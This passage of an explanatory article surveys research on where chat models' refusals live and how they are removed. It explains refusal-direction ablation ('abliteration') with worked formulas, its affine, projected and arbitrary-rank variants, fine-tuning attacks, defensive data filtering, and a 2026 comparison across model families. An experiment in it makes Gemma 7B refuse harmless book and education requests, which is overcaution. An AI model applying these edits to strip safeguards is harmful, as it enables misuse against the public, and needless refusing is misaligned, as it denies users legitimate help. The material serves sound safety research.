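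The researchers then tested this explanation by adding a training penalty for large shifts in the first five tokens of an answer. With the penalty, harmful fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. The model could still learn legitimate tasks, scoring 50.1 for summarising conversations with the penalty and 51.7 without it. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, because protecting them preserved most of the model's safety. However, the penalty cannot safeguard published weights, because anyone who fine-tunes them can leave it out.

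If safety training also made help unlikely after "Sure", say with a probability of 0.05, changing the opening alone would raise the chance of help only to 0.045. Qi and colleagues tried to do this by training on examples where an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, but fine-tuning on harmful data still overcame the model's safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) went further with preference training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. This made the model more resistant to supplied openings, which are easier to resist than fine-tuning. Other researchers have trained models specifically to withstand fine-tuning, with mixed results.

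### What safety training leaves in the weights

A different opening can lead to an answer only if the model also retains the ability that the refusals cover. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019. They made it less toxic through preference training on 24,576 pairs of ordinary and toxic text, then compared the weights before and after.

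Each layer's MLP adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each *v*ᵢ makes certain words more likely. The matching *k*ᵢ determines when this happens, because the function σ gives a large value only if *x* points in a similar direction to *k*ᵢ. Lee and colleagues found several vectors *v*ᵢ that promoted insults and swearing. Preference training cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 while leaving these vectors almost unchanged. Nearly every weight had barely moved, but many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted *x* away from the relevant *k*ᵢ, so the toxic vectors contributed less. When Lee and colleagues enlarged seven of the *k*ᵢ, the score rose to 0.458. They conclude that the training bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it.

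Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied behavior closer to a modern model's refusals than swearing in a small, old model is. They trained small models on an artificial language in which safety depends on the combination of a task and its object. The same is true in English, where a request to design a bicycle or give the history of bombs is safe, but a request to design a bomb is not. They compared three kinds of safety training, including supervised examples and preference training, and ran similar tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3 where they could.

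In each case, safety training made a small change to the MLP weights that moved unsafe inputs towards the null space of a weight matrix (the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero) and had little effect on safe inputs. Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why disguised requests get past safety training, and they found that the model processes such requests much like safe ones. Their result also fits the fine-tuning experiments. If refusing depends on a small, specialised adjustment to a model that can still do everything else, another small adjustment could cancel it. Abliteration makes such an adjustment without any training.

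### Filtering data to keep the refusals

Hartford filtered a dataset so that a model trained on it would not learn to refuse. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) filters datasets for the opposite purpose, removing the harmless-looking examples that would do most to make a chat model stop refusing.

Zhang and colleagues first examined what ordinary fine-tuning does to Llama-3-8B. After fine-tuning, the model's internal activations for harmful and harmless requests were still clearly separate, but they had shifted along a different direction, one associated with complying. They found this direction by comparing compliant and refusing answers to the same 100 harmful requests. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to recognise harmful requests about as well as before but answers them anyway.

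DataShield uses this direction to score each training example before fine-tuning. The score estimates how much further along the direction the example's answer lies than the model's own answer would. A high score means that training on the example is likely to make the model more compliant in general. Long answers to open-ended questions tend to score high, while answers that classify something or find facts in a passage tend to score low. A sentimental paragraph about the joys and trials of parenting was among the highest-scoring examples, and an explanation that cats do not have wings was among the lowest. Another high-scoring example told a child how to fake a fever and skip school, so some of the data labelled "benign" is not entirely harmless.

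To test the scores, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the highest scores and, separately, on the 1,000 with the lowest. The original model gave harmful answers to 12.75% of the requests in the DirectHarm4 test. Training on the high-scoring examples raised this to 91%, and training on the low-scoring ones lowered it to 2%. The choice of harmless examples can therefore greatly change how often a model gives harmful answers, which may help explain why the effects of ordinary data vary so much between studies.

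For a more realistic test, they took 10,000 random examples from each dataset, deleted the riskiest 20% and trained on the rest. The results on DirectHarm4 were:

| Harmful answers, % | Original model | All 10,000 examples | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 14.25 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.75 | 79.00 | 60.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 32.50 |
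| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 26.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.50 | 78.50 | 51.25 |

Filtering reduced harmful answers in all six runs, and by more than training on fewer examples would have. When another filtering method chose which 20% of examples to delete, Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful answers 58.25% of the time after training on Alpaca. But only one of the six filtered runs came close to the original model's safety, and the models trained on filtered Dolly still answered about half of the harmful requests.

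Filtering is an easy precaution for an honest user, who wants the refusals to survive. Scoring 10,000 examples took half an hour on one graphics processor. The filter may make the model less useful, because it tends to delete open-ended questions and brainstorming, which could be what someone building a writing assistant needs. A company that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service could also run the filter on everything its customers upload, whether or not they want it.

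Nobody can require a person who has downloaded the weights to filter the fine-tuning data. Someone who wants the refusals gone can keep the examples the filter would delete, or train on a few openly harmful ones. Users who do filter their data should still test the finished model on harmful requests, since fine-tuning on the filtered Dolly data left Llama-3.1-8B more than four times as likely to answer them as the original model.

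## Finding the refusal direction and deleting it from the weights

In the winter of 2023–24, a small group of researchers in an AI safety mentoring programme tried to work out how chat models refuse. They looked for a circuit, the neurons and attention heads that turn a harmful request into a refusal, but found only its rough outlines. As a fallback, they compared the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and found they could use the difference between the two averages to switch refusals off. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described the method that April in a preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and released the full paper in June. Hobbyists soon used it to edit published models, under the name "abliteration".

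### Subtracting two averages

The researchers run a chat model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the residual stream at the last token before the answer. By then the model has read the whole request and is about to choose its first word. At a given layer, call the average of the recorded vectors *m*_harm for the harmful requests and *m*_safe for the harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between them, scaled to have length 1:

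$$r = \frac{m_{\text{harm}} - m_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert m_{\text{harm}} - m_{\text{safe}} \rVert}$$

Individual requests differ in topic, length and wording, but most of these differences average out. Subtracting one average from the other leaves what the harmful requests share and the harmless ones lack. This works only if the two sets are otherwise alike. If every harmful request were a command and every harmless one a question, *r* would partly reflect the difference between commands and questions.

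Each layer gives its own candidate for *r*. Arditi and colleagues tried the candidates on a separate set of harmful requests and kept the one whose removal worked best.

A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that *m*_harm is (4, 3) and *m*_safe is (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *r* is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product *r*·*x* measures how far an activation *x* extends along *r*, and subtracting that much of *r* removes it:

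$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x)$$

For an activation of (2, 5), the dot product with *r* = (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. Subtracting 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.12, 4.16), leaves (−1.12, 0.84), whose dot product with *r* is zero. The edit removes the component along *r* and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. This deletes one of two dimensions in the example, but in gpt-oss-120b it would delete one of 2,880.

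### Removing the direction and adding it

A difference between two averages could merely correlate with refusal. For instance, the direction might reflect the presence of words about weapons, while the decision to refuse depended on something else. Arditi and colleagues therefore changed the activations and watched what the models did.

Arditi and colleagues first removed the component along *r* at every layer and token while the models answered 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and invasion of privacy. They report that this stopped refusals in 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

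Conversely, they then raised the component along *r* for 128 harmless requests to its average on harmful ones. In the example above, this would raise the component of a typical harmless activation from −0.2 to 4.8. The models began to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning, saying that this would be unethical and potentially harmful. When asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that gamification had no place there and could be addictive.

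In the preview experiments, the researchers chose the direction only for how well removing it stopped refusals. This didn't guarantee that adding it would cause refusals, so the second test is good evidence that the direction controls refusing.

Adding the direction at a single layer was enough to make the model refuse, whereas the researchers removed it at every layer. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) follows the same pattern. The reason may be that the residual stream is a running total, so a direction added at one layer stays there for all later layers to read. If someone removes the direction at only one layer, the next layer can write it back.

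When the researchers plotted the activations along the axes on which they varied most, the first axis alone separated harmful from harmless requests, and beyond a certain layer it coincided with the difference between the averages. They also found that adversarial suffixes, strings of apparent nonsense that make a chat model comply when added to a harmful request, suppressed the refusal direction inside the model. An attack that works through the prompt, without access to the weights, therefore seems to interfere with the same signal.

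Much of this built on earlier work that had extracted directions for many concepts by subtracting averages and used them to steer models. One group had found a harmfulness direction in Vicuna 13B, and adding it raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Another had steered Llama 2's choices between refusing and complying in multiple-choice questions, but could not stop it from refusing when it wrote freely. Arditi and colleagues' main advance was to stop refusals in freely written answers across many models, using a single direction for each.

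The researchers did not know how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how the direction then produces the words of a refusal. They also did not claim to know what the direction represents, and suggested that it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. A better method than subtracting averages might find a cleaner direction. They were not certain that the result would hold for larger models trained in other ways. Researchers still disagree about whether refusal has one direction or several.

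### Making the deletion permanent

So far the researchers had altered activations while the model was running, which requires special software. The same subtraction can be made once, in the weights. A layer writes to the residual stream through a matrix *W*, which turns the layer's internal result *z* into the vector *Wz* that joins the running total. Arditi and colleagues replace *W* with

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top} W$$

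Multiplying the new matrix by *z* gives *Wz* − *r*(*r*·*Wz*), which is the earlier formula with *Wz* in place of *x*. The new matrix's output is therefore the old matrix's output minus its component along *r*.

In two dimensions, take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} -1.12 & 1.12 \\ 0.84 & -0.84 \end{pmatrix}$$

If *z* is (1, 2), the original matrix outputs (4, 3), the average for harmful requests. The edited matrix outputs (1.12, −0.84), which has no component along *r*. The same is true for every input, because the edit removed *r* from each column of the matrix, and every output is a weighted sum of those columns.

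Arditi and colleagues make this change to every matrix that writes to the stream, which are the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors and the output matrices of each attention part and MLP. Since the stream is the sum of what these matrices write, it can no longer have a component along *r* at any layer. This is a rank-one edit, because every column of the subtracted matrix is a multiple of *r*. The edited model has the same file size and speed as the original and works in any program that can run the original.

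The edited models gave harmful answers to many requests that the originals would have declined. On HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests, three edited Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters gave harmful answers 78% to 84% of the time. The edited 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was also tested with Meta's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation that instructs the model to be safe. It gave harmful answers only 22.6% of the time with that prompt and 79.9% of the time without it. Someone who runs the model at home can leave the prompt out, so the higher figure is more relevant for published weights.

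The edit did little measurable damage in these tests. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell further, from 61.8 to 59.5.

The formula can remove any direction, including one a developer would want to remove. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) uses it to reduce refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Writing the change into the weights also helps here, because the edited model takes no more compute to run than the original.

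### What the edit takes from harmless requests

The average activation on harmless requests in the example, (1, −1), has a component of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 along *r*. Deleting the direction also sets this component to zero, which unintentionally moves the average to (1.12, −0.84).

The shift is small here because the harmless average happens to lie near zero along *r*, but it doesn't have to. Suppose we add (30, 40) to every activation, so that the averages become (34, 43) and (31, 39). Their difference is still (3, 4) and *r* is still (0.6, 0.8), but the harmless average now has a component of 49.8 along *r*. Deleting the direction would move every harmless activation by about 50, although the harmful and harmless averages are only 5 apart.

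Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that deletion treats zero as if it meant "no refusal", and that nothing justifies this. Activations often lie far from zero, and a behaviour's usual level in a network is rarely "none". A linear function of the activation must be zero when the activation is zero. An affine function also has a constant term, so its zero point can lie anywhere. Marshall and colleagues put the zero point at the harmless average:

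$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x) + r\,(r \cdot m_{\text{safe}}) + \alpha\,(m_{\text{harm}} - m_{\text{safe}})$$

The first two terms are the old deletion. The third adds back the component that a typical harmless activation has. The last lets the user choose how much refusal to restore. On average, the result has the component of a harmless request when α is 0 and that of a harmful request when α is 1. The table applies both edits to the example, with α set to 0.

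| | Before | Component along *r* | After deletion | After affine edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful average | (4, 3) | 4.8 | (1.12, −0.84) | (1, −1) |
| Harmless average | (1, −1) | −0.2 | (1.12, −0.84) | (1, −1) |
| Activation *x* | (2, 5) | 5.2 | (−1.12, 0.84) | (−1.24, 0.68) |

Both edits bring the two averages together. After plain deletion, they meet at a point where neither was before, which the model may or may not be able to process sensibly. After the affine edit, they meet at the old harmless average, so on average only the harmful requests move.

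Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten open-weight models, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to classify each answer as a refusal or not. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they compared it with simply adding a multiple of *m*_harm − *m*_safe. The effect of adding depends on the starting activation, so with the same multiple the model could answer a harmless request and refuse a harmful one. With the affine edit, the model answered both kinds at one setting of α and refused both at another. The control was imperfect, and the best results required values of α somewhat below 0 and above 1. A more elaborate method of erasing the concept did not improve the results and often made them worse.

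Their most striking result comes from a version of RWKV, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain deletion reduced its output to strings of numbers and broken words, while the affine edit kept it coherent. When they inspected the activations, they found that deletion was too strong an intervention in this model but not in Llama 2. We would expect this if RWKV resembles the example with the large offset and Llama 2 resembles the one without it.

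The affine account therefore explains why plain deletion can go wrong but often works. Deletion ignores the constant, which seems to be small enough to omit in many transformers. Restoring the constant in the weights takes an additional step, because *W*′ can only transform its input. The edited model would need a bias, a fixed vector that a layer adds regardless of the input, and many current models have none for the matrices concerned.

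### From a research result to "abliteration"

Arditi and colleagues released a notebook with their preview post. A developer known as FailSpy adapted it and published a software library and a collection of edited models. FailSpy's version became the basis of *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a tutorial published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 13 June 2024, less than seven weeks after the preview. The word "abliteration" blends "ablation", the researchers' term for removing part of a network, with "obliteration", and people now use it for many related edits as well. In July 2026, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) described abliteration as the standard recipe behind popular "uncensored" models.

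The researchers had discussed whether to publish. They argued that the method added no new risk, since anyone could already fine-tune the refusals away cheaply and the base models for all the chat models they studied were public. One of the project's supervisors had assumed that anyone who really wanted an edited model would fine-tune one, but wrote in a later review posted below *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*: "I was wrong on that one—there was real demand!" By then about 5,000 models on Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads each.

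The supervisor still doubts that publication made much difference, because edited models would have existed anyway. A determined person could probably have got one regardless, but the later growth in output that 10a Labs recorded suggests that publication may have led more people to make such models, and from more originals.

The supervisor explains the demand by saying that the edit is easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and that other people wrote good libraries and tutorials for it. The edit takes little computation. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, computing *r*ᵀ*W* takes 16.8 million multiplications, the same as passing one token through the matrix, and multiplying the result by *r* takes as many again. Editing all the matrices therefore takes no more computation than running the model on about two tokens. Nearly all the computation goes into finding *r*, which requires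 running the model on a few hundred short requests.

After the model processes each example, fine-tuning works backwards through the layers to compute how each trainable weight affected the loss, which requires keeping many intermediate results in memory. LoRA still needs this backward pass, but abliteration in its original form does not. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, says abliteration takes minutes.

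Abliteration often saves little money because fine-tuning is already so cheap, but it probably saves more effort. Most fine-tuning needs example answers of some kind, whereas abliteration needs only the requests, since it uses the model's activations before the answer begins. Nobody has to write or collect harmful text beyond the requests, or judge when training has gone on long enough. Some fine-tuning methods have since narrowed this gap, including Russinovich and colleagues' single-prompt method.

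### What later versions change

The results of plain deletion depend heavily on which layer supplies the direction and how strong the edit is, and early users mostly chose both by hand. The edit can also harm a model's other abilities. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), the change in scores on the math benchmark GSM8K ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. Most later versions still use a single direction but try to limit this damage.

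Projected abliteration addresses the same problem as the affine edit, but before the deletion. It removes the part of *r* that lies along the harmless average, then deletes only the remaining direction. In the two-dimensional example, this turns (0.6, 0.8) into roughly (0.71, 0.71), which is at right angles to the harmless average, (1, −1). Deleting the new direction therefore leaves the harmless average unchanged and moves the harmful average from (4, 3) to (0.5, −0.5). Unlike the affine edit, the method needs no constant, so it fits into the existing weights. However, it protects only the average, and an individual harmless request may still have a component along the new direction.

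*Projected Abliteration*, the post that introduced the method, measured the refusal direction in Gemma 3 12B and found that it pointed partly towards the harmful average and partly away from the harmless one. The post concluded that refusal combines a push towards refusing with a push away from complying, and that only the first should be removed. But the measurement hardly supports this, because subtracting the averages tends to produce the same pattern whatever the model is doing. If two averages have equal length and point in different directions, their difference always leans towards the one and away from the other. A simpler reason for the method, which Young also gives, is that the model probably needs any component shared with harmless activations for ordinary work.

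Deleting a direction also changes the lengths of the rows of *W*, each of which determines how strongly a layer writes to one of the numbers in the residual stream. In the example, the rows shrink from 2.24 and 5.10 to 1.58 and 1.19. The change is far smaller in a matrix with thousands of rows, but the later layers were trained on activations of a certain size, and a shift in scale could disrupt them. Some versions of the method therefore rescale each row to its original length after the deletion.

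Restoring the lengths brings back a little of the deleted direction, as the two-dimensional case shows. The rows need different amounts of stretching, so the columns no longer lie exactly at right angles to *r*. For models that rescale each layer's output before adding it to the stream, Young uses a variant that restores the lengths only as far as possible without bringing *r* back.

Automated search replaces the choices that people used to make by hand. A program tries many combinations of layer, direction and strength. For each edited model, it counts refusals of harmful requests and measures how much the edit changed the first-token probabilities of answers to harmless ones. It then looks for combinations that keep both numbers low. The user does not need to understand the method, but the search is slower than a manual edit because every trial runs the model again. *INSEP* (2026), a paper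 on defending models against such edits, attributes more than 5,000 community models to one program of this kind.

Errors in either of its two measurements limit how well the search can work. Programs usually count refusals by matching stock phrases in short answers. Young compared these counts with a separate judge model's classifications and found that they agreed on average but differed by about 7 percentage points for a given model.

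Several groups no longer assume that one direction is enough and delete a handful at once. Deleting each additional direction removes more of the space that the model uses for everything else, so this makes sense only when deleting one leaves many refusals.

The newest family of methods doesn't use a direction. The original edit gives the harmful and harmless activations the same average, but the two groups can still be spread out differently. Optimal-transport ablation, one of the methods that Young reviews, computes the smallest overall movement that would give the harmful activations the same average and spread as the harmless ones.

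Arbitrary-rank ablation treats the edit as an optimisation problem. For each matrix it changes, the program records the matrix's outputs for harmless and harmful requests. It then fits a small add-on of the form *BA*, as in LoRA, to keep the outputs for harmless requests the same and make those for harmful requests resemble them. The program fits each matrix separately and uses no example answers, so the method still avoids training the model as a whole. LoRA fine-tuning, by contrast, adjusts all its add-ons together to make the model more likely to produce certain words.

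With this method, nobody has to guess what form refusal takes inside the model. The fitting procedure can find any difference in how a matrix processes harmful requests, provided a small add-on can reverse it. But each trial takes longer, and the add-on may work better on the requests used to fit it than on others. The method's developer recommends it mainly for the latest models, on which the developer says deleting a direction tends to be "woefully inadequate".

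## Why the same edit works on some models and not on others

Arditi and colleagues reported that deleting one direction stopped refusals in all 13 chat models they tried. Later results have been less consistent. When Young deleted a single direction from Gemma 4, which Google released in April 2026, the model still refused as often as before. A different kind of edit brought its refusal rate below 1%. Researchers do not agree on why models differ so much, partly because they disagree about how models represent refusal.

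### One direction or several

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, argue that a single direction captures only part of refusal. They sorted a model's activations on harmful requests into 16 clusters and subtracted the harmless average from the centre of each. They then searched for the combination of two to seven of these directions whose deletion worked best. A judge counted harmful answers to 159 requests from HarmBench. These are the results for five of their eight models:

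| Harmful answers, % | No edit | One direction | Several directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | 15.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 38.9 | 96.3 |
| Qwen-7B | 43.4 | 81.1 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 | 78.0 | 96.0 |

One direction was nearly enough for Qwen-7B but did little to Llama 3. The comparison probably overstates the need for several directions, because the program tried at least 128 combinations and kept the best, while the single direction came from a much smaller search. The rate of zero for Llama 2 is also in doubt, because Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the higher rate that Arditi and colleagues measured with Meta's system prompt.

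Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions without subtracting averages. They used gradient descent, the procedure that trains the models themselves, to find directions that stop refusals when removed, cause them when added, and leave the answers to harmless requests almost unchanged. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every mixture

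$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of *N* directions *b*ᵢ that are at right angles to one another. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Not every direction in a cone worked equally well. In the Qwen models the weakest ones became much less effective as *N* grew, though less so in the larger models.

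A model can have many refusal directions without having many separate mechanisms for refusing. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting one direction could weaken another at right angles to it, because later layers mix the two. They therefore looked for directions where deleting either one leaves the other just as strong at every layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of these together stopped more refusals, but it took four of them to stop more than deleting the direction given by the ordinary difference between averages. The independent mechanisms seem to be real, but each is fairly weak.

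The difference between averages may also mix two signals, harmfulness and refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the instruction. According to the researchers' summary, a model may internally judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two directions as separable. Arditi and colleagues had left open whether their direction represented harm or refusal, and these findings partly answer that question.

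Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) find in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that one dimension is enough to control refusal. They define the dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably produce and suppress it. Adding directions should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. They tried one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked that the answers stayed coherent. One direction controlled refusals of harmful requests nearly as well as five. The three methods they used to calculate the directions gave different results, and all three worked on Qwen and two on Llama.

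Wang and colleagues also instructed the same models to decline every request, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Deleting the safety direction did little to stop these refusals. When they deleted five directions calculated specifically for this kind of refusal, Llama still refused and Qwen became incoherent. A system prompt could therefore cause refusals that abliteration does not remove, which might help explain why Meta's prompt protected Llama 2. However, when Wang and colleagues instructed the two models to refuse only harmful requests, deleting one direction still suppressed the refusals.

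Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found evidence for both views. They calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of criminal requests, questions too vague to answer, and tasks the model could not do. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or harmless.

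The choice of direction mainly changed the wording. With one direction the output emphasized that the model was not human, with another it included a claim not to understand, and with a third it included a warning about illegality. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The reason given in the output was a lack of knowledge after adding a direction specific to refusals over missing knowledge, and safety after adding one specific to safety refusals.

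Deleting the directions gave a different result. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting a direction calculated from a single kind of refusal reversed at most 14.1% of the refusals in a common test set. Deleting one calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81.1%, compared with 69.5% in Llama 3 and 87.1% in Qwen. The mixture also gave only one direction, so the number of directions mattered less than the range of requests used to calculate them.

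### How different refusals can share a control

Some invented numbers show how models can have several refusal directions and still need only one deletion. Suppose that later layers add up two numbers in the residual stream, and the model refuses if the sum exceeds 2. Harmless requests lie near (0, 0), requests about weapons at (4, 1) and requests about fraud at (1, 4). Subtracting the harmless average gives a weapons direction and a fraud direction with a cosine similarity of 8/17, or 0.47. Adding enough of either raises the sum and makes the model refuse harmless requests. Deleting them is more selective:

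| Sum after deletion | Weapons direction deleted | Fraud direction deleted | Average of both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons request (5 before) | 0 | 2.65 | 0 |
| Fraud request (5 before) | 2.65 | 0 | 0 |

Without the weapons direction, the model still refuses fraud requests because 2.65 is above the threshold of 2. The average of the two groups points along (1, 1). Although the activations differ in two dimensions, deleting that direction stops both kinds of refusal because the decision depends only on the sum, which changes only along (1, 1).

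Now suppose the model refuses if either number exceeds 1. Deleting the average direction moves the fraud request to (−1.5, 1.5), and the model still refuses because the second number exceeds 1. Stopping all the refusals takes two deletions in this case.

Real models may resemble either case. Piras and colleagues also tested single directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues' method. Deleting one from Gemma-2-9B raised harmful answers to 91.8%, compared with 38.9% for deleting the direction found by subtracting averages. One direction was therefore enough for Gemma, and subtracting averages had found a poor one. In Llama-3-8B, the same method reached only 32.1%, while deleting two of Piras and colleagues' directions reached 82.4%. That looks more like the second case, although the larger search may account for some of the gap.

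Joad and colleagues suggest why the first case might be common. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features, and found a small core of features shared by all the kinds of refusal, along with others specific to one subject or style. A direction computed from one kind of refusal would combine the core with the features specific to that kind, while a direction computed from a mixture of kinds would average out many of the specific features.

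### Five older models and their successors

If newer safety training has spread refusal over more dimensions, deleting one direction should work less well on newer models. The developer of arbitrary-rank ablation says this has happened. In November 2026, Young tested the claim on models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, editing an older and a newer release from each of four families: Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. Young also edited a fifth pair, made up of two smaller Qwen models. The newer release in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

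Young gave every method the same prompts and 100 trials per model. From each search, the program kept the version with the fewest refusals among those that stayed within a fixed limit on changes to the first token of harmless answers. The median search took 18 minutes on one H200 graphics processor for the methods that delete directions and 81 minutes for arbitrary-rank ablation.

Young then tested the chosen versions on 972 harmful requests not used in the search. Of these, 772 came from public test sets, and Young had compiled the other 200, which asked for malicious code. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals and harmful text, labelled the answers. The table gives the refusal rates for three of the pairs.

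| Refusal rate, % | Original | One direction | One direction, projected | Several directions | Arbitrary-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |

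The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. The two models refused about equally often before editing, but after the three direction-based edits the newer model's refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher on average. Arbitrary-rank ablation worked about equally well on both.

Gemma 4 is the most extreme case. Simply deleting one direction did not work. Even at 30 times the permitted change to the first token, every version the search found refused at least 98% of its practice requests. After arbitrary-rank ablation, the same model refused only 6 of the 972 test requests.

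The other two families do not support the claim. Arbitrary-rank ablation did much worse on the newer Qwen than on the older one, and it left more refusals in the newer model than deleting one projected direction did. Before editing, the newer Mistral refused more than the older one, 73.6% against 55.7%, but the direction-based edits brought both to similar levels. Arbitrary-rank ablation left 4.9% of refusals in the older Mistral and 4.2% in the newer one.

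Deleting several directions had no consistent advantage either. In six of the eight larger models, it left more refusals than deleting one projected direction. Young's version of Piras and colleagues' method searched a narrower range than the original, so it may have understated how well deleting several directions can work. Still, these results give little reason to think that when deleting one direction fails, the reason is generally that more directions need to be deleted.

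### Variation between runs, prompts and judges

Young ran each search on the larger models only once, although the searches involve chance. To estimate how much chance affects the results, Young repeated all ten searches on the two small Qwen models with a different random seed. The refusal rate changed in every case, by a median of 9.4 points and at most 25.2. After arbitrary-rank ablation, the newer small model's refusal rate was 14.2 points higher than the older one's with the first seed, but equal to it with the second.

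The standard deviation of a single run was 9.2 points, so the standard deviation of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times that, or about 13 points. Only 5 of the 16 differences between older and newer large models are at least twice as big as this, about 26 points. This assumes that the larger models vary as much as the small ones. Young also tried assuming that runs vary less when a model refuses almost everything or almost nothing. Among the overall increases for whole classes of edits, only the one for direction-based edits in the OLMo pair stood out from the variation between runs under both assumptions.

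Which model refuses more after an edit also depends on the test requests. After direction-based edits, Gemma 4 refused 4.7 points more than Gemma 2 on average. It refused 49.3 points more on the malicious-code requests but 6.8 points less on the public test sets.

The way researchers count refusals also affects how well an edit appears to work. The search program's phrase counts, taken from the first 100 tokens of each answer, differed from WildGuard's by about 7 points per model, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The difference was statistically significant in 25 of the 42 edited models. When applied to the full answers, phrase matching found 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard. One reason is that long answers often include a disclaimer near the end, which can trigger a match even if the model has already done what the user asked.

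Phrase matching over full answers agreed fairly well with WildGuard on the original models (kappa 0.73), but editing the models lowered kappa to 0.39. A second judge model agreed with WildGuard much better, at 0.82. This doesn't prove that the judges are right, because two models can make the same mistakes and no person checked the answers in Young's study. Earlier work that Young cites, which used human labels, found kappas of 0.37 for phrase matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for judges trained for the task.

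For arbitrary-rank ablation, the program's phrase counts on the practice requests also gave the wrong direction of change from the older release to the newer one in three of the four large pairs.

The increase for OLMo was still 32.3 points with the second judge, so the choice of judge explains little of it. The OLMo result had been open to further doubt because the same developer makes WildGuard and OLMo, and both OLMo releases had trained on about 50,000 prompts from the dataset behind WildGuard.

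### Why the newer models are not shown to be safer

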